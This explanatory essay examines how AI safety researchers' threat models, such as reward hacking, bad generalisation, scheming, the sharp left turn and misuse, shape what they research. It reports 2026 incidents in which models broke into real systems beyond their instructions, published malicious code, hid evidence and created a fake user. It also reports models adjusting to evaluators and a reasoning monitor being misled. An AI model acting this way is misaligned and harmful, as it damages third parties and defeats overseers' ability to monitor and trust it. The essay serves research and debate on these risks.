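# How AI safety researchers' threat models shape the work they choose

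## What threat models and research agendas are, and what it means for one to shape the other

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns catastrophes that have not happened, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Preventing a catastrophe requires some idea of how it could happen. Researchers call this idea a threat model, an account of what kind of AI system could cause a catastrophe, by what path, and through whose actions. Researchers disagree widely about which threat model is right. They also do very different work. Some prove theorems, some take neural networks apart, some test whether a chatbot could help a novice make a weapon, and some draft legislation. A natural guess is that they do different work because they have different threat models.

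Neel Nanda made that guess in public in 2021, when he was still new to the field, during a question-and-answer session with Paul Christiano on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on training AI from human feedback and was then setting up the Alignment Research Center. Nanda asked him why people had written down so few concrete threat models, and whether any neglected ones would lead to very different research priorities.

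In *AMA*, Christiano guessed at several reasons why concrete stories are scarce. Any such story is almost certainly wrong. A detailed one takes a long time to write, and it is demoralising when someone with the right background then notices where it is incoherent. It is also unclear how anyone would use the story once it is written.

This surprised Nanda, who had thought that researchers often started from a threat model and that different threat models led to different research interests. He contrasted someone who fears a world run by AI that no human can comprehend with someone who fears a machine that maximises a subtly incorrect objective. He asked whether this was a bad model of how researchers think.

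Christiano replied instead that most people have expectations about particular questions: how far AI systems will have preferences at all, how explicitly the systems will represent them, how those preferences will relate to the training objectives, and how well humans will understand the result. Combining these expectations into one story is a further step, and the story is the part most likely to be wrong. On this view, beliefs about AI can still shape research, but as a loose set of answers to separate questions. This makes Nanda's guess harder to check, because a researcher who can't single out one catastrophe might still choose projects based on a firm view that, say, nobody will be able to tell what an advanced system is aiming at.

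### Two senses of a term from computer security

Part of the misunderstanding was about the term "threat model". Christiano took it to mean a model of the whole space of threats, something "everyone can make for themselves". Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, said in the thread that he and (he thought) Nanda used it to mean one of the pieces into which that space can be divided. He compared this to security work, where an engineer picks one set of capabilities that an attacker might have and designs against that. Then he doubted the comparison, since a security engineer might hope to pick a threat model that contains every threat likely to occur.

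Both readings have a basis in computer security, where the term comes from. In *Security Considerations Guidelines*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) wrote the standard definition for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets the internet's technical standards. They defined a threat model as a description of what a designer assumes an attacker can do to a resource. The IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* describes the purpose of a threat model as outlining what threats exist, which is close to Christiano's sense, but adds that the 2003 guidelines also ruled some threats out of scope, which is closer to Shah's. Rescorla and Korver assumed that an attacker controls almost the entire channel between two computers but has not broken into the computers. A designer who accepts these assumptions therefore puts most of the effort into protecting messages in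 transit and much less into dealing with machines that an attacker already controls.

The purpose of a threat model is partly to leave some threats out. *SSL and TLS*, a text on the protocols that encrypt web traffic, warns that designers who never decide which attacks to ignore usually end in "complete deadlock", trying to counter everything. The vocabulary never quite settled, and in 2019 a contributor to an IETF mailing list was still asking, in a thread headed *definitions?*, whether the group could define "threat".

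Among AI safety researchers the narrower sense has become common. LessWrong's *threat models* page, a short glossary entry on a forum many of them read, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out, and credits Shah with the fuller version. Shah did not mention one limit of the analogy with security. An internet engineer who rules compromised computers out of scope can expect another engineer to be working on them, but if every AI safety researcher rules out the same catastrophe, there may be nobody else working on it.

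### Five worries, and the words for the work

Most of the threat models researchers discuss fall under five worries. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. In the version called scheming, the system deliberately hides its aims to keep or gain power.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The danger comes from the user, and the system may work exactly as the user wants.

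In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. This can happen without a malicious actor, and perhaps without any system obviously malfunctioning.

In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI that obeys them to take lasting control of a country or the world. This disaster requires the same obedience that misalignment researchers try to secure.

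Race dynamics are competition between companies or states that pushes each to take more risk than it would alone. A race causes harm mostly by increasing the other risks, because a developer in a hurry is more likely to release a system that is misaligned or easy to misuse.

These borders are open to dispute. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo observed that every speaker at the event accepted at least the categories of misuse and misalignment. He then proposed dropping the distinction. It is still somewhat useful for choosing work. A dangerous-capability evaluation, for example, tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. If the test shows that a model can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen, the developer has learned something important about misuse but very little about whether the model is scheming.

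A research agenda is a sustained programme of work with a stated aim, pursued by a person, a team or a funder. An agenda usually has a theory of change, the chain of steps by which its backers expect the work to reduce a risk. Christiano gave one for his new centre in the same session. The centre would look for an algorithm that works well in practice and that AI companies could adopt immediately. It would demonstrate its value and get companies to use it by publishing, talking to their staff, consulting for them, and advising people who press them to take alignment seriously. Those companies would be much better prepared for later, harder alignment problems. If adoption proved difficult, researchers would at least have a proposal they could all argue for.

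That chain shows how the work reaches the companies, but it includes no catastrophe, so it doesn't explain why they need the work, as a threat model must. Another reader asked Christiano to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and to say why it had happened. His best guess was that machine-learning systems generalise badly over long periods, so everything gradually goes wrong while people shout about it. That fits a search for better algorithms reasonably well. But he also guessed that developers would fail to use the best methods already available and that institutions would fail to respond to fairly obvious problems. Those failures are at least as strong a reason to work on regulation and company practice as to work on theory. One threat model can support several agendas, so researchers need other reasons to choose among them.

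### What a threat model needs before it can guide research

Shah gives the fullest account of how a threat model guides the choice of research. According to the abstract for *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), a talk he gave that February, it is notoriously hard to decide what to research in AI alignment, and threat models help because researchers can judge a piece of work by how much less likely it makes the scenario they describe. DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* later did the reverse, judging threat models by how useful they are for generating and prioritising projects.

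In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divided a threat model into a development model, which describes how people build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. He called powerful AI "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and deliberately left the level of power vague. He then went through examples in which one of the two models was missing.

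A utility maximiser is an idealised agent that scores every possible outcome and carries out whichever plan scores highest. The risk model for such an agent is well developed. More power, more resources and continued existence will usually help the agent achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so its plans will tend to include securing them, at human expense if necessary. Two kinds of remedy follow from this. Developers could build an agent that does not maximise, either through mild optimisation, where the agent stops at a good enough result, or through impact regularisation, where it loses points for changing the world too much. Or they could build a maximiser that learns the right goal from human behaviour.

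On the slide, Shah used a shrug emoticon to answer how likely it is that real AGI will be a utility maximiser, because this threat model has no development model. Without one, even two researchers who completely share a risk model don't know which project to start. If the maximiser is a program with an explicit objective written into it, they can add a penalty for impact directly to the objective. If it is a neural network that training has happened to push towards maximising, there may be no line of code that holds the objective, and they first need a way to influence what a network ends up pursuing.

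Shah's next two examples had the opposite fault. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, might lead to AGI, and so might training networks to predict text. Both routes seemed plausible to him in 2021, but he again had no answer when he asked what would avert the risk from such networks. A researcher with only a development model knows which system to study but not what to look for in it. Making a network faster, more accurate or more polite improves it, but without a risk model the researcher can't tell which of these improvements would prevent a disaster.

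Shah's own threat model, bad generalisation, covers both how the system is developed and how it goes wrong. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then something in the world changes; he suggested a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have a large effect on the world, but it no longer does what people want. The threat depends on the system adapting competently. Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, mentions a personal assistant that keeps scheduling in-person appointments through a pandemic, which is a mild failure because the assistant has not adapted at all.

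| Starting point | Development model | Risk model | How likely is this kind of AGI? | Work it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility maximiser | None | The best plan for almost any goal includes power, survival and resources | No basis for an answer | Mild optimisation, impact regularisation, learning the goal from human behaviour |
| Deep reinforcement learning, or language models | Neural networks learn from rewards or from text | None | Both plausible | No basis for an answer |
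| Bad generalisation | Neural networks learn general skills from diverse tasks | The world changes, and the AI stays capable but stops doing what people want | Debatable, but more likely than not | Better training objectives, interpretability, adversarial training, choice of data and architecture, a safe fallback |

Each kind of work addresses a step in the threat model. Interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, lets developers check whether the network learned the intended concept. Adversarial training searches for situations in which the network generalises badly, so that training can correct them. The choice of data and architecture affects how the network generalises to new cases. A system that recognises unfamiliar situations can revert to a cautious policy before it acts on a bad generalisation.

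The development model and the risk model also have to describe the same AI system. Someone could combine a language model's development model with a utility maximiser's risk model and seem to have a complete account, while skipping the argument that predicting text produces a maximiser. Wiblin's summary of a later interview with Shah shows how the development model can affect the risk model. Developers were then running reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most. This would more naturally teach models to grab short-term reward than to develop the long-range ambitions that would lead them to seek power. The way companies train AI thus makes the power-seeking risk model less likely and weakens the case for work aimed at that risk.

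Even with a complete threat model, a researcher still has to choose what to work on. Bad generalisation, for example, suggests five kinds of work, which Shah did not rank. To pick one, a researcher also needs a view of tractability (how much progress extra effort on the problem would bring) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already receives). Shah said that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model.

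### Work meant to help whatever the threat

Some researchers do not start from a threat model. Nanda's overview, published that December, sorts alignment research by motive into five approaches. In the first, researchers work on whatever would address a specific threat model. In the second, they plan how to build safe AGI and look for flaws in those plans. The third, which Nanda calls robustly good, favours work that seems useful in many scenarios. Researchers who think the field is too confused for any of this take a fourth approach and try to clarify concepts such as "intelligence" and "values". In the fifth, people recruit and train researchers, expecting that a larger field will be ready when the problems become clearer. Nanda now labels his longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, "extremely out of date", and many of his examples have aged, but the sorting by motive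 does not depend on them.

Interpretability is Nanda's main example of robustly good work. It might reveal that a network has learned a goal other than the one its developers trained for, or expose a dangerous system before release. It might also help researchers study misaligned systems more closely, and rival developers who understood each other's systems might find it easier to cooperate. Some of these reasons concern a single misaligned AI, while the last concerns conflict and competition. Nanda remarks that researchers on such topics often agree on how to proceed "while having wildly different motivations". He also admits that the reasoning is looser here than in work aimed at a specific threat. Many rough arguments support the work, so the case doesn't depend on any one of them, but a robustly good project can still do more harm than good.

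Shah lists interpretability as a remedy for bad generalisation, while Nanda lists it as a sensible bet for someone with no settled threat model. Little can therefore be inferred about what a person fears from their work on interpretability on its own.

A researcher can have no favourite story about the end of the world and still hold beliefs that affect their work. The overview ends with four considerations that Nanda thought were behind most of the disagreements that affect what people do. If AGI will resemble current systems, researchers should practise on current systems; if it needs new insights, conceptual work and robustly good work become more valuable. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would make alignment harder and give fewer warnings. Timelines, a person's estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive, matter because training new researchers takes years to produce results, while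 some experiments are useful now. And if alignment is very difficult, slowing AI down looks better than refining methods. Beliefs about these considerations are answers to particular questions, the kind of belief Christiano had described to Nanda in the spring.

### Three claims inside one guess

Nanda's guess that threat models lead to research interests can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

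The predictive claim is that someone who knows which threat model a researcher finds most likely can guess that researcher's projects better than chance. The logical claim is that if the threat model is correct, the researcher's project would make the catastrophe less likely. The counterfactual claim is that the researcher would choose different work if they believed a different threat model.

The case of a researcher who expects catastrophe from bad generalisation and works on interpretability supports the predictive claim and, given Shah's list, the logical claim too. A colleague might then convince her that terrorists armed with AI are the greater danger. If she moves to biosecurity or to dangerous-capability evaluations, her threat model was influencing her choice of work. But she might stay because she is good at interpretability, and only afterwards find a reason why it also helps against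 terrorists. Even if that reason is sound, her threat model did not determine her choice.

There are other cases where one claim is true and another is false. If people with quite different fears all conclude that interpretability is the best use of their time, a survey will find almost no relation between belief and work, even though each of them reasoned from belief to project and would have switched had they reached a different conclusion. A researcher can also pass the counterfactual test but fail the logical one, by responding to each change of belief with bad reasoning and moving from one project that would not help to another.

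If researchers' beliefs correlate with their work, the correlation does not show which produced the other. Beliefs can lead someone to a job, but a job can also change what someone believes. A new member of an interpretability team, for example, spends every day among people who think that opaque networks are the central danger, and has a reason to agree with them. Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability, addressed this possibility by telling readers that he had formed his views on the subject before he started. If his memory is right, the job did not produce those views, though something earlier could have led to both.

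The same sources contain two candidates for such a common cause, skillset and temperament. When a reader asked Nanda why he counted failures of coordination between AI systems as part of alignment, he answered that he wanted to reduce the risk from powerful AI however he could, and that given his skillset he mostly looked for ways to do it through technical research. His skillset determined the kind of work he did before any threat model played a part. Christiano had noticed that colleagues with "a more experimental bent" tended to be more optimistic on a cluster of questions about alignment, including whether people could get by with ad hoc fixes, and that their intuitions on these questions went together. A taste for experiments would explain why such a person runs them, and it might also explain the optimism. In that case, a person who lost the optimism because of an argument could still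 go on running the same experiments.

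## Choosing work when the worry is misaligned AI

Researchers who worry about misaligned AI may still choose different projects. An AI system can come to pursue something nobody intended in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another or make it worse. *Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a realistic intervention can promote alignment in one sense while being "actively counterproductive" in another. It attributes these tensions partly to background threat models and partly to differences over method and values.

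Researchers who worry about misaligned AI can recommend very different work depending on how they expect misalignment to arise. Training might reward the wrong thing, a learned goal might generalise badly, the model might scheme, or methods that work today might fail suddenly as AI becomes more capable.

### Training rewards the wrong thing

Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards whatever scored well, but the score only approximates what they want. A model scored on the money it makes might manipulate a market, and one scored on how compelling its results look might falsify data. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. A more capable model finds more ways to score well without doing what the developers intended, and the people scoring it find this harder to notice.

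*Threat Model Literature Review*, which eight members of DeepMind's safety team published in November 2022, summarises two routes from there to catastrophe. Christiano's route is slow. AI becomes extremely good at reaching easily measured goals. People correct the measures with laws and common sense, but the corrections fall further behind until human values no longer steer society.

Michael Cohen and colleagues describe a faster route. Suppose an agent earns reward for keeping a room at a set temperature, which a sensor reports. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: the reward depends on the room's temperature, or it depends on the number the sensor shows. A capable agent can run an experiment to find out which is true. Once it learns that the reward depends on the number, it tampers with the sensor and has a reason to stop anyone from repairing it. The DeepMind reviewers liked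 how clearly Cohen and colleagues stated their assumptions, but objected that they took for granted that the agent will want reward rather than something else it picked up in training.

On either route, the scoring is the place to intervene. This favours scalable oversight, which is research on helping people judge work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Other researchers score the steps a model takes as well as its result, or find and repair training tasks that have loopholes. Work that makes a network pursue its rewarded goal more reliably loses nearly all its value, because the goal itself is wrong.

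Cohen's version also implies that a more obvious remedy, making the reward more accurate, would achieve little, because the agent would seize the channel through which the reward arrives. The argument does not apply to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples of correct answers. Researchers who accept the argument therefore have a reason to look for ways of building powerful AI without rewards.

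### A learned goal generalises badly

In this account, which is close to Shah's own, the score can be perfect. Several goals would earn the same score on the training data. The network learns one of them, and developers find out which one only when circumstances change.

Better graders barely help here, because if two goals lead to identical behaviour on every training example, even a flawless grader will reward them equally. The work Shah recommends, such as interpretability and adversarial training, does help, as does research on predicting how a network will behave in a new setting.

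In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) calls a situation a dangerous input if an AI could succeed in going rogue there. Nobody can safely test an AI in such a situation, because a failed test would itself be the disaster. Carlsmith proposes four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions in situations where a rebellion could not succeed. Second, they make sure that it isn't merely pretending to be aligned. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over between safe situations until they can justifiably predict what it will do in dangerous ones. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

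Getting the AI to follow instructions requires accurate scoring, and checking whether it is pretending is a test for scheming. Only the study of how behaviour carries over is research on generalisation. A researcher with a single plan may therefore need results from colleagues with quite different fears.

Researchers disagree about how well generalisation has to work. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives might still be reliable enough outside its training. He is more optimistic about this than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although the idea of having to rely on such an AI alarms him too. If he is right, careful experiments on generalisation could be enough. If almost any departure from human values becomes fatal once AI is powerful, those experiments could meet their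 goals and still not prevent catastrophe.

### The model schemes

Ajeya Cotra's account, also in the DeepMind review, follows a model she calls Alex. A company in a race trains Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks and takes only the obvious precautions. Alex becomes a competent planner with long-term goals. It also learns what it is, how its training works and what its evaluators like to see. From then on, behaving well is Alex's best strategy whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is no longer evidence of what those goals are. Alex cooperates while people can correct it and takes power once they no longer can.

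Evan Hubinger argues that training could easily produce a model that behaves well in order to protect its own goals. By the time a model understands its training, it will have picked up some rough goals. Further training could replace these with exactly the right goals, or make the model pursue whatever its developers want. Or it could extend the rough goals into the long term, which would give the model a reason to behave well so that it survives with them intact. Hubinger thinks this last change is the easiest for training to make. The DeepMind reviewers found the argument not very rigorous, because it assumes that a model is already highly competent before it understands its situation and doesn't make clear how a rough goal becomes a long-term one.

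If scheming is the threat, testing a model's behaviour and correcting what looks bad is nearly useless. Cotra doubts that improving human feedback, asking Alex to explain itself or giving it more varied tasks would help much overall. The reviewers add that if developers train Alex specifically against taking control, it might just learn to seem safer.

Interpretability becomes much more attractive, but Hubinger thinks the timing is crucial. If developers use their tools to find deception and penalise it until they see none, they will get a model whose deception the tools miss. He wants them to read the model's goals early in training and prevent deception from developing. Someone who fears scheming could therefore see a penalty that reduces visible deception as dangerous, even though someone who fears flawed rewards could count it as progress.

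Other researchers accept that a scheming model may get past safeguards, and work on monitoring it. DeepMind's alignment team later added a post on evaluating and monitoring for scheming to *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, a collection that Vika (2022) began.

### Methods that work now fail suddenly

In the threat model Soares calls the sharp left turn, AI research at some point produces a system whose abilities generalise extremely well, to fields including physics, bioengineering and psychology. The techniques that had kept such systems aimed at good goals stop working at the same point, for much the same reason. Soares thinks that being effective has a logical structure that learning systems tend to acquire whatever their goal, but that nothing comparable pulls them towards the right goal. Alignment techniques that seemed to set a system's goal had only constrained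 its behaviour while it was weaker, and a stronger system can work around them.

Soares's main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproduction, but humans did not adopt reproduction as their goal when they became intelligent enough to understand this. The DeepMind reviewers pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, would be trying to instil a robust goal. They also saw little evidence of sudden jumps in machine learning, where abilities emerge gradually during training, though they granted that Soares's view does not predict such evidence. Ngo raised a different doubt, that the logical structure might support accurate thinking before it supports the pursuit of goals, in which case people would get a superhuman tool before a superhuman agent.

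A researcher who accepts Soares's account can intervene only before the jump. She might look for a theory that predicts which techniques will still work at much higher capability, or try to prevent anyone from building the system. MIRI has moved towards prevention. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. On this view, improving the behaviour of today's models is nearly useless, and could do harm if success made companies confident enough to continue.

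Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, holds a milder version of this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. He thinks present methods work, but that their success is poor evidence about what comes later. Optimists reply by induction that current models are aligned, and that each aligned model can help supervise a slightly more capable successor. This argument depends on the steps being small, which Soares denies.

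### How much of this researchers share

The DeepMind team had reviewed these threat models to choose better projects, and judged them by how much they helped with that. In an earlier report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe into six claims and multiplied their probabilities to get about a 5% chance of one by 2070, which he regarded as a lower bound. The reviewers found this useful for locating disagreements. But the report has no development model, which the reviewers said makes it hard to derive concrete research questions.

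They sorted ten threat models by the technical cause of the misalignment and by how it leads to catastrophe, either through a misaligned system seeking power or through many systems interacting.

| Technical cause | A misaligned system seeks power | Many systems interact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed rewards and bad generalisation together | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence-seeking AI), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | None |
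| Bad generalisation | Hubinger, Soares | None |
| Flawed rewards | Cohen and colleagues | Christiano (easily measured goals), Critch |

Eight of the ten end with a system seeking power, and five combine both technical causes. The number that involve power-seeking may be higher, because the reviewers analysed Christiano's slow story without it, even though his later comments suggest that he had it in mind. The reviewers' scheme classifies deception of the kind called scheming as something a power-seeking system does along the way, rather than as a cause.

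In a companion post, the team described a threat model that all its members found plausible. In it, developers scale up large networks trained on broad data and fine-tune them with human feedback, without needing many more fundamental discoveries. Flawed rewards and bad generalisation together produce a system that plans towards the wrong goals and seeks power. The system deceives its developers, so they fail to catch this. The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, since many of their threat models rest on similar arguments. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo puts the causes in chronological order, with flawed rewards dominating an early phase of training, followed by deceptive alignment and then bad generalisation.

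If two researchers accept the same story, it can explain why neither works on biological weapons, but not why one designs debates between AI systems while the other studies the inside of a network. That difference has to come from which step each thinks research can change, from their skills and employers, or from narrower beliefs on which they still disagree. The agreement DeepMind found is also fairly coarse. Soares and Hubinger share a row and a column in the table, yet Soares expects a sudden failure that almost no current work addresses, while Hubinger proposed a specific use of interpretability during ordinary training.

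### Single beliefs that lead to different agendas

Shah had already tried to isolate such narrower beliefs in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), which diagrams how contested hypotheses connect to the research approaches they support. The arrows mark evidence or loose support, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow them blindly.

One hypothesis is that the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal without limits. The main alternative is a large collection of specialised AI services, which together might be superintelligent without any of them having such a goal. Someone who expects a single agent will worry that it will get around any safeguard by finding the nearest unblocked strategy, and that nobody will recognise the failure in time, so they have good reason to demand near-proof that a system is aligned before anyone runs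 it. Someone who expects a collection of services instead can rely on correcting mistakes as they appear. Cottier and Shah call the belief about which form AGI will take a strong crux between the two approaches.

A second hypothesis is that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, which Nanda also counts among the main sources of disagreement. Cottier and Shah distinguish between a jump on the way to AGI, perhaps caused by a new algorithm, and a jump afterwards, most likely caused by an AI that improves itself. They thought that many researchers still expected some kind of jump, but a considerably smaller share than a few years earlier.

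Their discussion of corrigibility shows how this belief alone can affect which work a researcher chooses. A corrigible AI tries to help its overseer and keeps improving its picture of what the overseer wants, so small errors in alignment tend to correct themselves. Two researchers might both want to build such a system and fear the same outcome if they fail, yet have little reason to work on the same project. The one who expects gradual progress can run experiments, see what breaks and fix it. The one who expects a sudden jump can't count on having that many attempts, and may want a mathematical theory of preferences first.

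Cottier and Shah also asked whether existing machine-learning methods would scale to AGI. They gave two reasons for choosing foundational research over work on current systems: doubt that the methods scale, and a belief that alignment needs deep insights into intelligence even if they do. In 2016, Christiano had argued for working on ordinary machine learning. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, finds that this has become the field's default approach, although people have forgotten Christiano's argument for it. The rapid progress of machine learning since 2019 has greatly weakened the first reason for foundational research but left the second intact, so a theorist who held both could consistently continue doing it.

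One commenter noted that the diagram leaves out misuse and non-technical beliefs, such as whether AI developers will be careful by default. The diagram shows which work would make sense given a belief, so it supports a logical link between threat models and research, but it contains no data on what people who held those beliefs actually did.

### What the incidents of 2026 favour

The four accounts predict different behaviour from current models. If flawed rewards are the main danger, we should expect models to cut corners to complete their tasks, and to do so more after training on tasks with loopholes. If the danger is bad generalisation, we should expect habits that were harmless in training to cause harm in other situations. A scheming model would behave well when it thinks people are watching, hide what it does at other times, and have aims beyond its task. Soares's account predicts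 little about current models, except that alignment methods may seem to work on them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine, and its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

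In July Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdrew this view. Investigators had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and rerun it from points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Across the cases, they found that models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and pursued their tasks recklessly. They found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

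This fits flawed rewards better than scheming. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape test environments more often than others. In its simplified simulation of an earlier attack on the AI company Hugging Face, none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs. However, if training directly rewarded biased reasoning, the milder forms should have become more common during training, and they did not. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

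Bad generalisation also explains some of the behaviour. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes the model correctly judged that nothing was real and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. Anthropic suggests that such training may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, and that assumption does damage on the real internet.

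Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic had left early tasks of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The lower score supports more such work, but it does not show which account is correct, because the tasks change both what training rewards and the range of situations it covers.

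The lack of concealment is only modest evidence against scheming. Investigators found the cases by searching transcripts for signs of internet access, a method that works well for finding recklessness but poorly for finding hidden aims. Mythos 5 was also readier to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, which researchers often justify by the fear of scheming, did badly even without a schemer. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning's talk of a simulation persuaded it, but flagged about half when the investigators removed the reasoning.

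A separate incident not covered by the September assessment did involve deception. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute on "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", mostly from an agent running on Mythos 5. Christiano described the case in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent posted malicious code, encountered human maintainers, hid evidence of what it had done and created a fake user to vouch for its request. It lied to outsiders to finish an assigned task. It would have been scheming only if it had hidden its aims in order to keep or gain power.

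Christiano opened those lectures by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field gives the same reason that underlies the first account: training gives AI systems an incentive to score highly, which is different from helping people, and they are learning to game the grading.

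Christiano also said that systems notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This behavior fits a model that seeks a high score and a schemer equally well, since both have a reason to work out how the grading works. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out what the model does when it believes it has no score to gain and nobody to fool, which is hard to arrange with a system that looks for signs of a test.

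The incidents also don't settle whether alignment methods will fail suddenly. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Newer models have behaved better so far, but Soares would expect this kind of improvement before the jump too.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, Christiano says that the work the incidents favour, fixing reward hacks and building better graders, will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right about both, a researcher who starts on better graders now has strong evidence that the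 problem is real, but may have only a year or so before better graders stop being enough.

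## Choosing work when the worry is misuse

Better graders and tests for scheming do little against misuse, because the danger comes from the user. A researcher who worries about misuse has to study attackers as well as AI systems, especially what stops most attackers today.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin breaks misuse scenarios down into mechanisms, actors, incentives and vulnerabilities. The analysis is meant to inform decisions such as which capabilities companies should agree not to create, which customers they should keep away from their best systems, and which rivals would be most dangerous if they developed transformative AI first. Martin notes that researchers have studied many of these scenarios less deeply than misaligned AI, and Martin's own ratings of likelihood and severity rest on intuition.

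Researchers can choose research more easily if they write the threat model as a chain of steps that an attacker with a certain level of skill and money must complete to reach a harmful goal. Most people who would like to cause the harm fail at one of these steps. Researchers need to specify which one, and how much AI helps people get past it.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a small criminal gang wants to shut down hospital computers and demand a ransom. The gang has to find a flaw in software that hospitals run, write a program that exploits it, break in, spread through the network and collect the money. Its members can do all of this except write the exploit, which takes expertise they can't afford to hire. An AI could make the attack possible by writing a working exploit, but not by improving the ransom note, which the gang can already write.

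A dangerous-capability evaluation for this threat should therefore test exploit writing and measure how much better the gang does with the AI than with a search engine. Evaluators can also test the whole chain. When the US standards agency NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, they had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, which is a separate finding because a model may be able to do something dangerous and still refuse.

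Safeguards on access are meant to keep a capable model from helping a criminal gang. A developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use, or sell only to customers it has checked. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a strict version. In May 2026, the company was giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and withholding it from the public, because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. But a hospital's security staff may need the same exploit-writing skill to test their defences. Anthropic lets verified security professionals work without some of the safeguards, and Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company later merged its programmes into three tiers of access.

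Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns the skill. Both measures fail if the gang gets a different model or a stolen copy of this one. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's controls. Safeguards on access therefore depend on protecting the weights.

Societal defences make an attack fail or do less damage without changing the attackers' AI. A hospital that has patched a flaw is safe from exploits of that flaw, whichever model wrote them.

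The chain for a biological attack has the same form, but the obstacle may be different. Someone with good instructions can still fail at the laboratory work, so a written test of a model's knowledge could miss the step that matters. Martin considers bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying near-term weapons, partly because AI can contribute to them through software alone. The laboratory step is a reason to doubt that software alone is enough in biology. But vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than most software patches, so there is more reason to stop a biological attack early in the chain.

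### A state attacker, or public weights

States already employ people who can write exploits, and AI lets those people attack more targets at lower cost. Refusals designed to stop novices do little to stop them, and a state may be able to steal a model's weights or train its own model.

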